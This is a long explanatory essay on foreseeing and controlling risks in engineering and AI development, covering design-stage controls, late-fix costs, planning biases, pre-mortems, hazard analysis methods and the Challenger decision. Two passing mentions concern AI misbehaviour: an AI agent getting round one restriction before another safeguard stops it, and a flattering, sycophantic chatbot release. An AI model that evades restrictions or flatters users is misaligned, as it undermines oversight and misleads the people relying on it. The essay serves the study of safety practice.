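An architect can choose any of the five types of control. A site manager who receives finished drawings cannot easily move the ventilation units, and is left mostly with training and harnesses. These measures are weaker and depend on people doing the right thing every time. When Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking, for example, it gave up an engineering control and relied more heavily on its rules for operators, which are an administrative control.

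The ranking is a rule of thumb. An engineering control can itself create a hazard, as the piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor did.

### Evidence from construction sites

Lingard, Saunders and colleagues (2015), in *The relationship between pre-construction decision-making and the effectiveness of risk control*, tested whether earlier decisions are associated with better controls. They studied 23 building and engineering projects, 13 in the United States and 10 in Australia or New Zealand. From these they examined 43 "features of work", such as a roof structure, a retaining wall or a sewer line across a creek, each of which posed a particular safety problem. The team held 288 interviews with clients, designers, contractors and others to find out who had decided what, and when, and supplemented these with site visits and project documents.

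For each feature, the researchers listed the hazards and scored the measures taken against them, from 5 for elimination down to 1 for protective equipment, or 0 if there was no control. The average was the feature's score. They also calculated the percentage of controls chosen before construction began. The American and Australian researchers scored a sample of each other's cases and agreed on 21 out of 24.

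In an invented example, a school needs new ventilation units, and the job involves three hazards: falls from the roof, heavy lifting and electric shock. Suppose the designers put the units on the ground (scoring 5), choose lighter ones (4) and specify a locked enclosure around the live parts (3). The average score is (5 + 4 + 3) / 3 = 4, and the designers chose all the controls before construction. Now suppose they specify only the enclosure (3) and leave the rest to the contractor. The units go on the roof, so the contractor issues harnesses (1) and trains the crew to lift safely (2). The average falls to (3 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 2, and the designers chose only a third of the controls before construction.

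Across the 43 real features, early decisions correlated strongly with higher scores (0.737, where 1 would be a perfect straight line). A correlation this strong would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.001). Statistically, timing accounts for about 54% of the variation in scores.

Differences between countries complicate this result. The 23 features from Australia and New Zealand averaged 3.69, and the 20 from the United States averaged 2.48. The published averages and standard deviations imply that country alone accounts for about 57% of the variation, slightly more than timing does. If project teams in Australia and New Zealand also tended to make safety decisions earlier, the pooled data could show a strong correlation even if timing made no difference within either country. Lingard and colleagues intended to analyse the two samples separately, but they report only one correlation, for all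 43 features.

However, country may also be part of the explanation. Every Australian jurisdiction requires building designers to consider safety and the United States does not, so Australian law may have led to earlier decisions and, through them, better controls.

Even a correlation within one country would not show that deciding earlier improves the controls. A client who cares about safety may both start early and pay for better measures. Teams may also deal first with the hazards that are easiest to design out. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to assign some projects at random to an early safety review, or at least compare similar projects with similar hazards.

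The scores also describe types of control, and Lingard and colleagues left it to later research to test whether higher scores go with fewer injuries. They had good reason not to count accidents, which are too rare and erratic on a single site to measure safety well. But averaging the scores can give odd results. A feature with one hazard eliminated and another ignored scores 2.5, which is higher than the 2 given to a feature with administrative controls on both hazards. Because the researchers recorded only whether a decision came before or after construction began, they could not test the steep early part of Szymberski's curve.

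### Tracing accidents back to design

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, analysed 34 incidents in which industrial control systems failed. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that the primary cause was an inadequate specification in 44% of incidents and faulty design or implementation in another 15%. Changes made after the system had entered service caused 20%, so care at the design stage would not have been enough on its own. The incidents also date from 1995 or earlier, since HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats the analysis from its 1995 edition.

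In construction, the best-known figures come from Michael Behm, whose 2005 article found a link to design in 42% of 224 deaths. Behm (2004), in *Establishing the Link between Construction Fatalities and Disabling Injuries*, the dissertation behind the article, explains the method. Behm asked three questions about each death:

- Did the structure itself fail because of its design, or prevent workers from using temporary protection?
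- Would a design suggestion that someone had already published have reduced the risk?
- Would a new design suggestion have reduced it?

Behm linked a death to design if the answer to at least one question was "yes". For example, a worker covering ductwork fell through a skylight opening, and Behm judged that including a guardrail around the skylight in the design would have reduced the risk.

Three further studies cover other kinds of work. *The Role of Design Issues in Work-Related Fatal Injury in Australia* (Driscoll, Harrison and colleagues, 2008) used coroners' records. Safe Work Australia, a government agency, examined deaths involving machinery, plant and tools. *Design as a contributor to chemical process accidents* (Kidam and Hurme, 2012) analysed accidents involving equipment such as pipes, reactors and storage tanks.

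| Study | Sample | Share linked to design |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | 34 control-system incidents | 59% (44% specification, 15% design and implementation) |
| Behm | 224 construction deaths | 39%, and a further 3% "maybe" |
| Behm | 226 construction deaths and disabling injuries, from other records | 21%, and a further 4% "maybe" |
| Driscoll and colleagues | 210 deaths at work | 37% definitely or probably, 14% possibly |
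| Safe Work Australia | 523 deaths involving machinery, plant and tools | 12% clearly, 24% possibly |
| Kidam and Hurme | 284 chemical accidents | 79% |

Kidam and Hurme also report that Kinnersley and Roelen (2007), among others, attributed 50% to 90% of accidents and incidents in fields such as aviation, railways and nuclear power to design errors.

Much of this spread comes from differing definitions. Kidam and Hurme counted a design error whenever the accident report recommended a change to the process or its operating procedures. About 41% of the changes involved no hardware, and some concerned only settings or manuals. Under this definition, a thorough investigator who recommends many changes will find many design errors. When Kidam and Hurme counted all the factors contributing to accidents, design made up only about a quarter of them.

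Behm's definition is broad too. The structure contributed to only 4.5% of the 224 deaths. Behm linked other deaths to design because a design suggestion would have reduced the risk, which is a weaker test than whether the worker would have survived. Most of the 226 cases from other records were injuries, and Behm found fewer links there, largely because the files contained less information. The share of cases linked to design therefore depends partly on how much the investigators wrote down.

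Behm's most frequent suggestion, applied 47 times to the 224 deaths, was to build in attachment points for lifelines, guardrails and scaffolding. These are useful, but people still have to work at a height, and a lifeline protects only those who clip themselves to it. So even when a death is linked to design, designers could not always have removed the hazard.

Design often contributes to accidents, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many deaths better design would prevent. Almost every accident involves something that somebody designed, and a researcher looking for a better design can usually imagine one. Lingard, Pirzadeh and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the link between early constructor involvement in project decision-making*, praise a British study of 100 construction accidents for a more careful conclusion, which was that design changes could have reduced the risk in almost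 half of the cases but might not have prevented the accidents. The evidence as a whole supports a claim of that strength.

### The cost of late fixes

Advocates of considering risk early also argue that it saves money. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the software engineer Barry Boehm published data showing that the cost of fixing an error rose steeply as a project went on, by a factor of about 100 in large systems. Boehm and Basili (2001) put this claim first in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, writing that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during the requirements and design phase. The qualifier "often" was new, and they added that the ratio is closer to 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems.

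In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found that nearly every citation for this effect led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. One later report listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book used data from real projects. The others included invented examples and a pen-and-paper exercise.

The researchers then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time and about 47,000 defects. Developers typically took 13 minutes to fix a requirements error if they caught it when reviewing the requirements, and 24 minutes if they caught it when testing the whole system. For design errors, the time rose from 11 minutes to 13. The largest increase for any type of error was threefold, and it was the only increase that was statistically significant.

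This is good evidence against a universal law, but it does not refute Boehm and Basili's claim. They were writing about fixes after delivery, and the data from the 171 projects did not cover that stage. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies also found enormous increases before delivery, so these projects should have shown them. Most of the projects were also small, typically with six or seven people working for about two months, and Boehm had already found a flatter curve for small projects. All of them used the same development method, which requires developers to inspect their work at each stage, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes it.

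Jones's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* reports a moderate increase in the time needed to fix about 7,000 defects in a project that produced safety-critical software. Fixing time rose roughly with the square root of the number of phases between making a mistake and finding it, so a mistake found four phases later took about twice as long to fix as one found in the next phase. Jones adds that finding mistakes early also costs money. Some people will not read a requirements document carefully but will happily try out a working program.

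Steep increases in the cost of late changes are easier to explain in physical products, because a late change can mean new tooling and repairs to every unit already sold. Tan, Otto and Wood (2017), in *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development*, studied drone development at a large aerospace firm and found that problems detected late took more than ten times as much rework. They also cite the copier maker Ricoh, where correcting a design defect cost $35 during design and $690,000 once the machines were in the field.

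Some of an AI developer's decisions are probably harder to change later than others. Staff can reword a model's instructions in an afternoon, while a change to what the model predicts may require new data, retraining and another round of tests. Even a fault that costs the developer little to repair can harm people before anyone finds it.

### A wrong target that testing could not reveal

This happened with the American health-care model that used past spending as a proxy for illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports that, at the hospital studied, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The model did not use race as an input, but it learned to predict, correctly, that Black patients would cost less.

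Developers usually test a model by withholding some data and comparing the model's predictions with what actually happened, so a model built to predict cost is judged by how accurately it predicts cost. The health-care model predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so it could have passed even a check for racial bias. Improving its accuracy or running a larger test on the same target would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the model's scores with patients' actual illnesses, which showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

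They then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and about 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The choice of target, which developers have to make before training begins, therefore had a large effect on who would be offered help.

The case supports considering risk early, but it also shows that late fixes are not always difficult. After the model was in wide use, the researchers worked with its manufacturer on a version that predicted both health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. In the hierarchy of controls, this came close to eliminating the hazard. The delay mattered mainly because patients had already missed out on care.

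### The Collingridge dilemma

In hindsight, it seems obvious that the developers should have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need, but early in a project people often do not know which questions will matter. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this problem the centre of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to decide what to change. By the time the effects are clear, other equipment, businesses and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Szymberski's curve leaves out knowledge, which usually grows as influence falls.

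The drone project shows how serious this objection is. Tan and colleagues found that engineers later revised more than half of the decisions made in the concept phase. In complex systems, engineers may discover conflicts between requirements only during testing, so a careful review at the start could have missed many of them. The figures come from one firm, but they suggest that early decisions can be unusually likely to be wrong and unusually expensive to correct.

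Collingridge's answer was to keep early choices reversible. People who expect to make mistakes should prefer options whose faults will show quickly and cost little to correct. Software engineering offers some evidence that this works. Boehm and Basili report that good architecture, which confines most changes to small, self-contained modules, can greatly reduce the extra cost of late fixes, even in large critical systems. Menzies and colleagues found little increase in the cost of late fixes, and suggest that modern tools and methods may explain why. If so, their results partly support Collingridge's advice, because engineers developed many of those tools and methods to make change easier. In the health-care case, following his advice would have meant collecting direct measures of illness from the start, so that staff could compare them with the scores and switch targets if necessary.

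Organisations can also learn more early on by using structured methods such as hazard analysis or by involving people who will work with the finished system. Lingard, Pirzadeh and colleagues found that, for features of work with above-average safety scores, builders had played a more central part in discussions before construction. The analysis covered only 13 features and has the same weakness as other correlational research, but builders plausibly helped, because they know how people will do the work and designers often do not. A hospital's billing staff or doctors might similarly have known that spending was a poor guide to illness.

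Some choices cannot be made reversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, and withdrawing a faulty model does not undo the harm it has already caused. Flexibility can also become an excuse to leave difficult decisions to operators and users, which Kroll and colleagues call "kicking the can". Early assessments, which some AI laws now require, are therefore likely to be most useful when they focus on the decisions hardest to undo, such as what a model should predict and what it may do without a person's approval.

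## How people foresee risks and what structured methods add

An early assessment can cover only the risks that someone thinks of, and people are often bad at imagining how their own plans will fail. Psychologists have identified several errors that help explain why. Organisations use structured methods to compensate for these errors. Some of these methods take an hour, and others take months.

### Optimism about plans

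The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, even when similar tasks have overrun before. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could, but they took about 55.

People predict how their work will go by imagining that it goes to plan. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues asked participants to write pessimistic scenarios too, but they dismissed these as implausible and kept to their optimistic predictions. In earlier experiments the researchers discuss, giving reasons against a favoured belief affected people's confidence more than giving reasons for it. This suggests that people seldom look for contrary reasons unless asked.

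The order in which people plan also affects their time estimates. In four experiments reported in *Backward planning*, participants who worked back through the steps from the finished task predicted later completion times than those who planned forwards. Optimistic schedules matter for safety because tests and reviews often come last, when no spare time is left.

### Outcome bias and near misses

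Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked participants to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a patient with heart disease. Participants rated the decision more highly when told that the patient survived than when told that he died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both cases.

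People who judge decisions in this way will learn little from near misses, which end well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested this with a story about a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager skipped a peer review and did not investigate a possible design flaw. Participants read one of three endings:

- The mission succeeded without trouble.
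- The flaw caused a problem, but the craft could still send data because the sun happened to be in a favourable position.
- The flaw caused the same problem, the sun was in an unfavourable position, and the craft was lost.

Although the manager had made the same decisions each time, participants judged the manager about as favourably after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and more harshly after the loss.

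In another experiment, participants directing a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on when a sandstorm was likely. They knew that a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Dillon and Tinsley told only some of them that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three-quarters of those told this drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and argue that near misses make people feel safer. A rover with a 40% chance of failing in each storm still has a 22% chance of surviving three in a row (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so three escapes should be little comfort. Outside a laboratory, people aren't told the true probability, so past escapes are some evidence of safety, but a few escapes are only weak evidence. Ten safe trips in a row are more likely than not even if one trip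 in 20 ends in disaster.

*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate danger and take more risks when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. People are more careful when they interpret it as a disaster that almost happened.

Markman and Dyczewski, in *Mental Simulation*, illustrate the difference with a driver who pulls out without looking and narrowly avoids a lorry. The driver can compare the escape with a crash and feel lucky, which encourages complacency, or imagine the crash as if it were real, which is unpleasant but encourages care. In an experiment with word puzzles, people who vividly imagined having done worse improved more afterwards than people who compared that imagined result with their actual one.

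People more often see a near miss as reassuring than as a warning. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, from an American association of workplace-health specialists, describes safety professionals as almost alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened. Leaders may be able to change this. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of the US space agency in which staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance. If an AI agent gets round one restriction and another stops it, staff can record either that the safeguards worked or that only one was left. Both may be true, but the second is more likely to lead to a repair.

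### The pre-mortem

A pre-mortem is an exercise in which a team assumes that its project has failed and writes down the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein, in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), contrasts it with an ordinary critique, in which people ask what might go wrong. In a pre-mortem, they ask what did go wrong. Collins, in *The premortem*, summarises Klein's procedure:

1. The team learns about the plan.
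2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone works alone and writes down every possible reason, including those they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or for political reasons.
4. Starting with the project manager, people take turns to read out one reason each until the team has recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

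In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software to help military planners organise air campaigns. A member who had said nothing in earlier discussions pointed out in the pre-mortem that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

To support the method, Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened improves "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", a figure that others often repeat. He cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. But as Collins points out, the experiment showed only that people gave about 30% more reasons. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. They also found that people gave more reasons when they were told that the event was certain, and that describing it as past rather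 than future made less difference. So the leader's statement that the project has failed probably matters more than imagining a move into the future.

Requiring people to take the failure as given may also help with the problem that Newby-Clark and colleagues found, because it stops them from dismissing a pessimistic scenario as unlikely.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested how a pre-mortem affects confidence in a plan. According to Collins, they asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic, using one of five approaches. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. This result is useful if the students were too confident to begin with. But nobody carried out the plan, so it is unknown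 whether their final judgement was more accurate.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, came closer to measuring the quality of the ideas. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others held a pre-mortem. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project on which the scenario was based.

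This is the best evidence for the method, but it comes from one scenario, and the two groups differed in more than one respect. In Klein's procedure, people write alone before they speak. People who work alone and then pool their ideas usually produce more ideas than people who brainstorm aloud, so silent writing may explain part of the advantage. A team could adopt silent writing without imagining any failure.

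There is less evidence that pre-mortems change what people do. Fifty-two army cadets, working in teams, completed six timed field exercises, half of them after a pre-mortem and half after a standard military review of the plan. They committed fewer fouls after the pre-mortem and took no longer to plan. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports less encouraging results from three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results or set themselves goals. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined succeeding. But they blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck and the weather, and were no more likely to act to improve their results.

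Gandhi's participants worked alone, whereas a project team has a manager whose job in the final step is to change the plan. Spectators also have little control over basketball results. Even so, an AI team could easily blame an imagined failure on careless users or a reckless competitor. The leader can guard against this by asking everyone for at least one reason for the failure that the team could act on.

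Outside the laboratory, EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 pre-mortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged the technique highly effective at drawing out risks. Like the 30% figure, this finding mostly concerns the length and content of the lists people produce, and the contractors were assessing a method they already used and liked.

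Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used pre-mortems in government, warn that news of a pre-mortem or its results may leak and weaken support for a strategy. Participants may also use the exercise to water down or delay a plan in a futile attempt to remove all risk. Miller and Rosenblum therefore ran theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. That may make people more candid, but nobody can later check which warnings the group heard. ISO, by contrast, advises documenting disagreements and assumptions.

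### Devil's advocates and sincere dissent

Some organisations instead appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that included a person who sincerely held a minority view with groups that included one of three versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the role-players did.

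This is probably because listeners can treat an assigned objection as part of a game. They do not have to wonder why an intelligent colleague believes it, and the role-player will probably drop it when the meeting ends. An organisation cannot produce sincere dissent on demand, but it can avoid excluding people who already have doubts. A pre-mortem may help because it asks everyone to criticise the plan, so people with real objections do not stand out. They may still not feel safe enough to voice those objections at other times.

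### Three kinds of hazard analysis

Pre-mortems and dissenters both depend on what people happen to think of. A hazard analysis is a structured procedure for finding how a system could cause harm, in which people examine every part of the system, whether or not that part worries them. Engineers have developed many such procedures, and the three below each start from a different description of the system.

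| Method | What goes in | What analysts ask | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of parts or steps | How could each one fail, and what would happen then? | A ranked list of failures with their causes and effects |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | A design divided into sections, with the intended behaviour of each | What if there is none, more, less or the reverse of what the designers intended? | A list of deviations with causes, consequences, safeguards and actions |
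| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | The losses to prevent, and a diagram of who or what controls what | When would a command or decision be unsafe? | Unsafe control actions, the scenarios behind them, and safety requirements |

Suppose a team is analysing an insulin pump in which an algorithm chooses the dose. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers first used on military technology in the 1940s, the team considers how each part could fail, one part at a time. The glucose sensor might read too high, causing the algorithm to order too much insulin and the patient's blood sugar to fall dangerously low. Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores, so a failure with scores of 9, 3 and 6 would get 162.

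Multiplying the scores can produce a misleading ranking. A rare but fatal failure that is easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, and a moderate nuisance 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so a team that works down the ranking would deal with the nuisance first. Because an FMEA considers failures separately, analysts can also overlook accidents in which every part works as specified.

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. A team takes each section of a design, states what should happen there, and applies a fixed set of guide words to that intention. For the pump, insulin should flow at the rate the algorithm sets. "No" flow might mean a blocked tube, "more" a stuck valve, "as well as" an air bubble in the insulin, and "late" a dose that arrives well after a meal. For each deviation, the team records possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and assigns someone to deal with any gap.

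The guide words are useful because they make people consider deviations that nobody has experienced. But they require a clear statement of what should happen. "More" is easy to interpret for a flow of insulin and much harder for the answers of a general-purpose chatbot, because its designers cannot list everything people will use it for.

Leveson and John Thomas developed STPA for systems in which the danger may lie in how people, software and machines interact. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) describe its four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of what they can control. They then draw a diagram of the controllers, which may be people, organisations or algorithms, showing what each one controls, what commands it gives and what feedback it gets. Next, they look for commands that would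 be unsafe in some circumstances. Last, they work out how a controller could give such a command, and write requirements to prevent it.

A command, or "control action", can be unsafe in four ways: it comes when it should not, does not come when it should, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. For example, the insulin pump's algorithm might order the right dose for a meal that the patient then decides not to eat, which makes the command unsafe even though no part has failed.

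According to Dobbe, a controller needs a goal that includes safety, the power to affect the system, feedback about the system's state, and an accurate model of how it behaves. A person's model is what they believe about the system, and accidents often happen when this belief no longer matches reality.

### An STPA of a release decision

The same steps work when the controller is a manager and the control action is a signature, for example when a company is about to release a chatbot that answers questions about medicines.

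The loss to prevent is injury to a user. The hazard is a publicly available chatbot that gives dangerous advice about doses. The analysts draw the boundary around the release process, which the company controls, and leave out what users already know about medicine.

In the control diagram, a release manager is above the engineers who put the chatbot online. The manager's control action is to approve the release, and the feedback is test scores and a report from the safety reviewers. The analysts then consider how an approval could be unsafe.

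| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The manager approves the release although reviewers have found dangerous errors |
| Not given when it should be | The manager holds back an update that would correct dangerous advice already reaching users |
| Given too early | The manager approves the release before the reviewers have finished |
| Applied for too long | The approval still stands after engineers have changed the model |

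For each unsafe action, analysts write down who takes it, in what circumstances, and which hazard it leads to. For the early approval, they might write: "The release manager approves the release before reviewers have tested advice on children's doses, so a chatbot that gives dangerous advice may reach the public."

They then ask how a competent manager could come to do this, and what would prevent it:

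- The manager's screen shows "no problems found" both when reviewers have finished and when they have barely started. The company should display "not tested" and "passed" differently.
- The reviewers cleared an earlier version, and the manager believes that their result still applies. The company should attach every result to one version of the model.
- Under company rules, silence from the reviewers by a certain date counts as consent. The company should require an explicit decision.

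The manager lacks feedback in the first scenario, has a mistaken belief in the second and follows a bad rule in the third. None of these managers is careless, so telling managers to be more careful would do little.

The method still depends on what analysts think to ask. OpenAI's staff completed their planned checks on the flattering version of GPT-4o, so analysts who checked only whether approval came before the end of a review would have found nothing wrong. They would also have had to ask whether the review, which had no test for sycophancy, gave enough information to justify approval.

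### How much these methods find

Researchers can test whether an analysis of a system missed hazards by having two teams analyse it or by applying two methods to it. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Validity of Prospective Hazard Analysis Methods*, did this at a clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs. They held two workshops on the same day, one using a health-care version of FMEA and the other a looser set of "what if" questions. The FMEA workshop identified 72 risks and the "what if" workshop 61. Fewer than half of the risks from either workshop came up in the other. The workshops' findings also overlapped little with the risks the clinic already knew about from staff interviews and investigations of past incidents.

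The overlap gives a rough idea of how many risks both workshops missed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by catching two samples and counting how many fish are in both. If the workshops shared 30 risks, about the most that the published result allows, the formula gives a total of 61 × 72 / 30, or about 146 risks. Together the workshops would have found 103 of them and missed about 43. A smaller overlap would imply that they missed more. The formula assumes that the workshops worked independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true here, so the result is only an illustration.

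Two groups can use the same method and still list different failures. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) had two groups at the same hospital trust apply FMEA to the use of the same antibiotics. Fewer than a fifth of the failures were on both lists. The choice of method may also matter less than advocates of particular methods suggest. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system and got similar results.

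These comparisons involve few systems, and a hazard that only one team finds may be trivial. But the comparisons still give organisations good reason to use more than one method, to involve people with different jobs, and to doubt any claim that a completed analysis proves no serious hazards remain.

### What AI developers do in practice

Most of this evidence comes from industries where regulators require hazard analysis. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people who worked on or taught the engineering of complex systems, including a safety lead at a driverless-car company. All eight thought considering hazards was important, but only one mentioned a formal process that their company tracked.

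Their reasons had a lot to do with time. One interviewee had tried their own new hazard-analysis method at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said the work never ends, because developers have changed the system by the time analysts finish reviewing it. Teams tracked hazards in spreadsheets, and one company would not pay for specialised software. Machine-learning models are also difficult to divide into parts that analysts can examine one by one, as an FMEA requires.

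Other obstacles were organisational. One team left its designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although designers often know most about how people will use a product. Some engineers withheld details from safety staff whom they considered insufficiently technical. Some organisations avoided looking for hazards because a record of a known risk could make them liable, a commercial version of Miller and Rosenblum's worry about leaks. In a better example, one company paid a bonus to employees who had reported a possible failure that later occurred.

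One consultant complained that some clients did hazard analyses mainly to please younger recruits. This is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation carries out a safety procedure without achieving its intended effect on risk. Kroll and colleagues similarly criticise AI developers for audits and documentation that nobody has shown to make systems safer.

Eight interviews cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers approached 37 people, mostly through personal connections, and those who agreed were probably more interested in safety than most. Two asked to see the questions in advance so they could get approval to answer them. The interviews took place before developers began to rely on AI agents for much of their programming. That reliance has made it even harder for a slow analysis to keep up.

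Rismani and colleagues tried to adapt STPA to AI in a guideline called PHASE. They applied it to three systems: a model that warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. The researchers kept the basic steps but made several changes.

They counted more kinds of loss, including loss of privacy and creativity as well as injury. They also allowed the same component to play different roles. For example, the sepsis model is an adviser if doctors are free to ignore it, but in effect becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to act on its alarms. Traditional STPA usually assumes that a system's abilities are fixed, so they added scenarios in which a model's abilities change through retraining or wider use while its safeguards stay the same.

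The results include organisational causes. In the image-generator case, one unsafe action arose when developers received incomplete safety requirements or did not have time to meet them before a deadline. A common scenario in all three cases was missing feedback between teams, for example when developers used a dataset that others had put together years earlier and could not ask them about it.

This makes PHASE a promising way to describe how an organisation contributes to a hazard, but the evidence for it is limited. The lead researcher carried out the analyses, then checked them against published work and with experts. No second team analysed the same systems, so the results can't be compared across teams as they were by Potts and colleagues. The researchers also had access to the developers, in one case through monthly meetings over eight months, and a product team with a release in three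 weeks would not have time for that.

Language models may reduce the time needed to foresee risks. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that people use while writing the instructions for an AI application. It shows news about similar AI failures and uses a language model to suggest who might use the application, whom it might affect and how it might harm them. After using it, the 42 participants were better at identifying harms on their own.

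Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to carry out STPA on a car's emergency brakes and a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT was unreliable alone, but with careful human involvement the results could be better than those of human experts. Today's models are far more capable, so they may be more reliable on their own. A faster analysis could be repeated after every change to a system, which would answer one of the complaints Martelaro and colleagues heard. However, someone with the authority to change the design still has to read the list of possible hazards, and a list of 700 takes much longer to check than a list of 70.

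## How schedule pressure and past success lower the standard of proof

An organisation can find a hazard, study it for years and still carry on until the hazard causes an accident. Production pressure, the pressure to deliver sooner or more cheaply, makes this more likely because it competes with safety work. The normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed it, also makes an accident more likely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed that idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

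### Damage to the O-rings

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and the designers did not expect hot gas to reach either. In November 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring.

According to Vaughan, NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol responded to this and later surprises in much the same way. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, recorded it formally, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. The reviews drew on engineering tests by Thiokol, which suggested that a ring could lose considerably more rubber than any had lost in flight and still seal the joint. Engineers therefore came to see erosion as an expected condition with a known margin rather than a departure from the design, and each safe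 flight seemed to confirm that margin.

They then accepted worse damage. In January 1985, after the coldest launch until then, they found that hot gas had blown past primary rings. Later that year they learned that a primary ring near a rocket's nozzle had failed to seal at all, and that gas had begun to erode the backup. NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches but waived it for every flight that followed.

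On the evening before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected a freezing night. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly, and they advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. According to Barkett and colleagues, engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but by then the people who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe. This shift in the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because a launch that would have been stopped under the old rule can go ahead.

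The evidence linking damage to temperature did look inconclusive that evening, because the engineers had seen damage after one of the warmest flights as well as after the coldest. They might have made a better case by including the flights without damage. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F (18°C) had damaged seals between segments, compared with only three of the warmer flights. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended the launch.

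### Did the managers gamble?

Many people believe that the managers knew the danger and took a chance. NASA wanted to fly far more often than it had been flying, and it had already postponed this launch several times. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their advice to accommodate a major customer. Barkett and colleagues call this the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which people weigh the pros and cons of breaking a safety rule and decide to do it.

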